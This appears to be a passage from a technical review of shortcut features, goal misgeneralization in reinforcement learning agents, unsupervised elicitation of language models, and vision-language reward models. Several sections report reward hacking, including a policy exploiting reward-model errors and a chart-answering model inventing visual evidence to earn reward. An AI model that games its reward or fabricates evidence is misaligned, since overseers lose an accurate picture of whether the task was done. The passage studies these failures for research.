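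Later tests suggest that much simpler methods can match most of ICM's results. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83–100%. The benefit did not last when they increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 points, while the unsupervised methods they tested improved less, and some collapsed to near chance. They did not test ICM at that size.

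They also found that the consistency rule behind the TruthfulQA result used the correct labels to determine which answers had to receive the same label, so one obvious answer could reveal the others. When they ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Knowing when to stop would require correct labels.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and other methods on data with added features that competed with truth. In place of ICM, they used a simpler method that reuses predictions and needs less compute. In one experiment, the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered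 accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2, perhaps because the model represents these features less prominently.

The competing feature can also occur naturally in the data. On a collection of political statements, nearly every method predicted political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked for factual accuracy. Canavan and colleagues then tried combining several unsupervised probes and adding labelled examples from an easier task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. Both approaches helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in the applications where these methods would be most useful, because nobody would have correct labels to check the results against.

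## From shortcut features to misgeneralized goals

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives wrong labels, while a network that chooses actions may skilfully carry out the wrong task. In reinforcement learning, an *agent* tries actions and receives a numerical *reward* that depends on the results. Training adjusts its *policy*, the network that chooses the actions, to earn more reward. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

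### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle new levels. A character starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. Only the coin earns a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin. The reward had been correct throughout training, but running to the end had earned as much reward as seeking the coin.

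An agent that only runs to the right picks up some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Engineers who know about the failure can reduce it fairly easily. Langosco's team found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels helped greatly.

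The trained network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases, so the two had learned different proxies for the coin.

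In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents went to the gem 89% of the time. Robinson and colleagues' contrastive encoders also favoured colour over shape, though they were trained on different images and with a different objective.

This kind of failure can occur when the training levels vary enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new levels, and some proxy correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. Langosco's team expect agents to favour proxies that use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

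### What counts as a goal

Running to a wall could be a goal or merely a habit. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other that it is following a fixed rule from observations to actions. They diagnose goal misgeneralization when the reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

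where the left side is the path's probability under the goal-seeking explanation. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking for paths that led to the goal's old position. For paths that imitated a policy lost in unfamiliar places, it gave about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A model is *capable* of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent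 a goal internally or to want anything.

One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and lost reward at every mistake, even though its inputs included the reward. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. In a milder case, Shah and colleagues showed the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, in which it had to ask for the missing values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6 before answering.

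### Three reasons to miss the coin

Suppose an agent's policy runs on a frozen encoder that someone else pretrained. The agent might miss a coin because the encoder doesn't represent the coin, because the policy uses the wall as a proxy for it, or because the policy can't handle the new level.

| Cause | Probe for the coin | Behaviour when the coin moves | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder lacks the coin | Near chance | Skilled run to the wall | Change the encoder |
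| The policy uses a proxy | Accurate | Skilled run to the wall | Train on levels that separate coin and wall |
| The policy is incompetent | Either result | Dies or gets stuck | Train on more varied levels |

An agent whose encoder does not represent the coin behaves the same as one that has learned a proxy goal, and both can count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent whose frozen encoder lacks the coin does not qualify, because no quick tuning of the policy would let it find the coin. Complete *feature suppression* is therefore a capability failure under this definition. An agent whose encoder keeps the coin but makes the wall much more prominent fits the definition better.

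CoinRun doesn't separate these cases cleanly, because the agent learned its encoder and policy together. Maps of the pixels that affected the critic did occasionally highlight the coin, which is weak evidence that the network represented it.

The error can also lie in the reward. If a learned *reward model* gives points for reaching the wall, an agent that runs there is doing what its training rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this *goal misspecification*, in which the training objective fails to capture what people intended. Checking the agent's score on its training reward helps to tell this problem from misgeneralization, because the score is high when the reward is misspecified and low when the agent has misgeneralized. One system can have both problems.

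### Objectives that leave out what control needs

Some mutual-information objectives omit information that an agent needs even when training maximizes them perfectly. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, compare three. With $Z_t$ the representation at time $t$ and $A_t$ the action, they are

$$J_{\text{fwd}}=I(Z_{t+1};Z_t,A_t),\quad J_{\text{state}}=I(Z_{t+k};Z_t),\quad J_{\text{inv}}=I(A_t;Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)$$

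The forward objective rewards predicting the next representation from the current one and the action. The state-only objective rewards the same prediction without the action. The inverse objective rewards inferring the action that led from one representation to another.

Rakelly's team prove that a perfect maximizer of the forward objective keeps enough information to learn the best policy for any reward that depends on the state. The state-only and inverse objectives have no such guarantee. Suppose each action opens or closes a gripper with equal probability, chosen at random each time. The gripper's current position is then independent of its next position, so it contributes nothing to the state-only objective. It contributes 1 bit to the forward objective, because the action determines the next position. The inverse objective gives an encoder no reason to represent things that the agent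 can't control, so a driving agent's encoder might omit the colour of traffic lights.

The researchers tested this on a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained policies on their outputs. The inverse encoder represented the fruit poorly, and its agents learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A decoder given the state-only encoder's output predicted the gripper's position only about as well as chance, so the best its agents could do was to move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward encoder worked well in both games.

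These omissions differ from backgrounds suppressing digits, because exactly maximizing the information shared by two views would have preserved the digits. The agents also became less competent, rather than learning to pursue a wrong goal skillfully. The experiment therefore shows that a gap in pretraining can limit an agent's behaviour, but does not show that the gap can redirect that behaviour toward a different goal.

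Rakelly and colleagues also added coloured circles to the background. The forward encoder still worked even when the circles bounced around the screen, but the researchers warn that a more complex moving background could use up the capacity of an encoder of limited size. In *H-JEPA*'s robot experiments, prediction alone failed and adding an inverse task helped, which suggests that each objective can make up for what the other misses. Prediction encourages an encoder to keep information about things the agent can't control, while the inverse task encourages it to keep information about things the agent can control.

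### Skills that differ by a knee angle

Mutual information can also serve as the reward itself. In *skill discovery*, an agent practises a set of distinct behaviours before anyone gives it a task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used method, DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the software draws a skill label $z$ and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to identify the label from the states the agent visits. The reward is

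$$r_z(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where $q$ is the discriminator's probability for the true label and $p$ is the probability of drawing it. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states.

Suppose there are four equally likely skills. If the discriminator identifies each one with certainty, the robot earns a reward of $\log_2 4=2$ bits at every step. It can earn this by walking north, south, east or west, or by standing still with its knee at one of four slightly different angles. Mutual information measures only how reliably the states identify the skill, so once identification is perfect, making the behaviours more different doesn't increase it. This resembles the *saturation* of a contrastive loss, but in contrastive training the limit was on the estimate, while here the true mutual information has reached its limit.

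Eysenbach and colleagues recognized the problem and added a term that rewards random actions. A skill that moves randomly has to stay well away from the others to remain identifiable. The simulated robots did learn to run, hop and flip. But Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) found in *METRA* that DIAYN and a related method covered little ground. They also found that earlier skill-discovery methods failed to discover locomotion for a simulated quadruped or humanoid when the input was camera images. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes the same criticism and gives an example of two sets of skills with equal mutual information, one of which explores much better.

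METRA adds a notion of distance. It learns a map $\phi$ from states to vectors and trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^\top z\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert\le 1$$

for any two states one step apart. The sum reduces to how far the agent has moved in the direction $z$ between the start and end of the episode. If $z$ has length 1 and the robot can reach a new knee angle in three steps, that change can earn at most 3. A place that takes at least 100 steps to reach can earn up to 100. METRA therefore favours differences that take a long time to produce. In a comparison with 11 earlier methods, it was the only one that discovered varied ways of moving for the quadruped and humanoid from images.

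Researchers disagree about whether the improvement requires abandoning mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues showed in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) that METRA's objective for learning $\phi$ is approximately a contrastive bound on mutual information. They replaced the objective with such a bound and roughly matched METRA on most tasks. But, as in METRA, they left the bound's term for negative examples out of the policy's reward. When they included it, so that the policy maximized mutual information alone, a simulated ant discovered no skills. So a contrastive bound seems adequate for training the representation, but not as the whole reward.

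METRA's distance is still a design choice, and a distant place isn't necessarily one that people want a robot to visit. *UpSkill* (2026) applies a mutual-information skill objective to language models to make their responses more diverse. There, a small difference in wording could in principle identify a skill just as well as a different solution method could.

### CLIP as a reward model

Engineers can also reward an agent for matching a text description. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) rendered each state of a simulated humanoid as an image. The reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of that image and of a prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They wrote no reward function by hand and did not fine-tune CLIP.

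The humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and the splits. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips 64% of the time, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg. One of the authors judged the videos, counting an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

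Irrelevant features of the image had a large effect on the success rate. With the simulator's original appearance, the robot learned to kneel with a 36% success rate. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised the rate to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The target pose had not changed, so the reward depended on appearance as well as posture. The original rendering may have been too unlike CLIP's training images, so this isn't necessarily a shortcut.

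To reduce the influence of irrelevant features, the researchers used a second prompt, "a humanoid robot", as a baseline. With $g$ and $b$ as the vectors for the goal and the baseline, and $s$ for the image, the revised reward is

$$R(s)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,s+(1-\alpha)s-g\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the line through $b$ and $g$. Setting $\alpha=1$ discards every difference that does not lie along this line. In the kneeling task, intermediate values agreed better with human labels than the plain reward did. The line can still include a shortcut if photographs with "kneeling" in their captions tend to share some other feature, and it can omit part of what kneeling involves.

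*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) uses a reward that is even closer to CLIP's training task. The reward is 1 if the probability that an image matches the goal's description rather than an alternative goal's exceeds a threshold. The formula for this probability is the same as in InfoNCE, with the alternative goals as negatives. If the goal is an open drawer and every alternative involves a cup, an image could earn the reward just because it has no cup.

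### Errors that a policy can find

An occasional error matters little in a classifier, but training can lead a policy to exploit it. Suppose a reward model is wrong about only one state in 1,000 and assigns that state the maximum reward. The model is 99.9% accurate on randomly chosen states, but a policy that learns to reach the faulty state and stay there keeps receiving the maximum reward without doing the task.

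*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) argues that false rewards for failures are more common than missing rewards for successes, and may do more harm. It traces some of these false rewards to errors in cosine similarity. *MARVL* (2026) warns that similarity scores can also rise because of image-text matches unrelated to task progress. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot was trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

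Newer reward models, which answer questions about images or videos, still make such errors. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robots, gave five out of five to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to be placed on, and two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *VLAW* (2026) found that a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL too often reported success when a robot had failed. Counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives in 40 hand-labelled trajectories.

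Qwen3-VL takes its vision encoder from the contrastively trained SigLIP family, so an encoder's shortcut could contribute to errors like these. But the studies don't isolate the encoder, so the language model or the fine-tuning could be responsible instead. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes similar errors in reward models for text, which may favour long answers, particular formatting or agreement with the user. Those models don't use images, so this kind of failure doesn't require contrastive image training.

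A model can also exploit its reward while giving a correct final answer. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts earned a high reward for a correct answer while inventing the visual evidence. All of these agents did well on the reward they received, so their behavior is an example of misspecification. It shows that a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, but not that the policy has misgeneralized a correct reward.

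### Robots that respond to the background

Evidence about policies themselves increasingly comes from robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) defines a spurious correlation as positive mutual information, in the training data, between actions and task-irrelevant features. Such a correlation lets a policy rely on irrelevant features such as the background, but doesn't show that the policy does so.

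*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot policy that used background colour as a shortcut. The robot had to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrations used two strategies equally often, but each strategy appeared more often with one background colour. In the test, a white background often led the robot to pull the book out horizontally even when another book lay on top of it, causing the top book to fall. The robot succeeded 44% of the time. After the researchers identified the demonstrations that caused the failures and rebalanced the data, it succeeded 84% of the time. Because this removed most of the failures, they seem to have come mainly from the demonstrations and not from pretraining. It is debatable whether the robot had a wrong goal or only a wrong method.

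*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) considers a case closer to a wrong goal, in which a robot may confuse its instructed task with the task its training data associated with the camera view. The proposed remedy is to train the policy on predictions of future representations while suppressing features such as lighting and background.

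Research on goal misgeneralization still relies mostly on simulated worlds. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with more than 100 sequences of training stages and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, aiming to predict an agent's behaviour from its training. According to the paper, researchers know comparatively little about how successive stages shape an agent's goals. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning raises a similar question.

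*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their maximum regret across levels instead of maximizing their average reward. *Regret* is the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the agent earns. Suppose 1% of levels have the coin somewhere other than the end, and an agent that runs right misses all of those coins. It still earns 99% of the maximum average reward, so learning to get the remaining coins would barely raise its average. But its regret in the worst level is an entire coin, so minimizing maximum regret heavily penalizes the proxy of running right. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when an agent approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes maximum regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did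 not always find the ideal policy. The method depends on having levels where the coin is not at the end, which engineers may not think to include.

### The argument from pretraining to goals

The concern that pretraining could give agents wrong goals combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining can make a shortcut more prominent than the intended feature | Planted digits, marks and backgrounds; hospital traces in pathology models | Strong for planted shortcuts, moderate for natural ones |
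| Systems built on the encoder inherit the imbalance | Truck and X-ray classifiers; agents in the fruit-catching game | Good for classifiers, limited for policies |
| The shortcut predicts reward in later training | True by design in CoinRun; backgrounds in the bookshelf demonstrations | Depends on the task |
| The agent learns the shortcut as its goal | Coins and coloured objects in games | Strong in games, untested for shortcuts from pretraining |
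| The agent stays competent when shortcut and goal separate | CoinRun and the sphere-following agent | Strong in games, weak for robots |

The connection between the first two claims and the fourth is the weakest point. CoinRun agents learned a proxy without contrastive pretraining, so we can't tell from those results whether a biased encoder makes a wrong goal more likely. Unsupervised probes of language models sometimes found the most prominent feature instead of truth, which makes such an effect plausible. But those probes had no reward to correct them, whereas a policy receives feedback on every episode.

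Shortcut features can lead to misgeneralized goals more directly through a learned reward model. If the model scores a shortcut as success, a competent policy can find the error, as happened in the failed nut assembly. It remains uncertain whether contrastive pretraining caused the error in that case.

None of these experiments traces a single shortcut from contrastive pretraining to a policy's goal, although other work may have. Rakelly and colleagues come closest, but in their experiments missing features made agents less competent rather than giving them a different goal.

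Researchers could build such an experiment from a game like CoinRun. Each level would contain a coin and a banner. For pretraining, they would collect frames in which the two objects' positions are independent, then train three sets of encoders:

- In the first set, each level's banner has a unique pattern that appears in both views, while the coin's pattern changes between views.
- In the second, the coin has the unique shared pattern and the banner's changes.
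- In the third, both patterns change, so neither helps with matching.

They would then freeze the encoders and train identical policies on identical levels. In these levels, plain objects would appear side by side in random places, and only the coin would give a reward. The test levels would put the objects far apart. If pretraining shapes the goal, agents with banner-trained encoders should go to the banner more often than the other agents.

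Interpreting the result would require several controls. Probing each encoder for both objects' positions before reinforcement learning would show whether it failed to encode the coin's position or only made it less prominent. Rewarding the banner instead of the coin in half of the runs would show whether one object was easier to see. Levels with an invisible coin would measure how often the agent picks it up by accident, as in the original CoinRun study, and deaths would measure incompetence. Briefly training the agent on levels that separate the objects would apply Shah and colleagues' test of capability. Repeating the experiment without freezing the encoder would show whether reward feedback corrects the bias, which matters because engineers often fine-tune the whole network.

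### How pretraining could make the intended goal easier

Pretraining could also have the opposite effect. If agents favour proxies because they are easier to learn, an encoder that makes the intended feature easy to use removes part of the proxy's advantage. In the earlier last-layer example, the classifier misclassified a dog with the wrong watermark as a cat because the encoder gave the watermark a larger value (±3) than the animal (±1). If these values were swapped, the smallest weights that fit the same training photographs would be 0.3 for the animal and 0.1 for the watermark. The classifier would then label that dog correctly, with an output of $0.9-0.1=0.8$, even though the training photographs still did not separate the two features.

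Rocamonde and colleagues provide some evidence that larger encoders help. They trained the humanoid to kneel with each of four CLIP models as the reward. It succeeded every time with the largest model and never with the other three. Agreement between the reward and human labels improved gradually with model size, so the sudden jump in success probably reflects a threshold that the policy needed to pass. Larger CLIP models also lost less accuracy on animals in unusual places.

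The kneeling result covers one task and two random seeds per model. It shows that a larger encoder can give a more accurate reward, but not that the reward stays accurate when a shortcut no longer accompanies the goal, because none of the tests separated kneeling from a feature that usually occurs with it. Richer pretraining can also make more proxies easy to use, as CLIP's ability to read text did with the truck logo.

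Even a perfect encoder would leave some goals undetermined. If every training level puts the coin next to the wall, the agent gets the same reward whether it seeks the coin or the wall, and only its existing biases can lead it to prefer the coin. Prompts have the same problem when they leave out part of what people want. Rocamonde and colleagues expect better models to interpret prompts more accurately, but they expect the risk of a misspecified reward to grow as tasks become harder to describe in a single sentence. They recommend independent monitoring of agents that learn from automated rewards.
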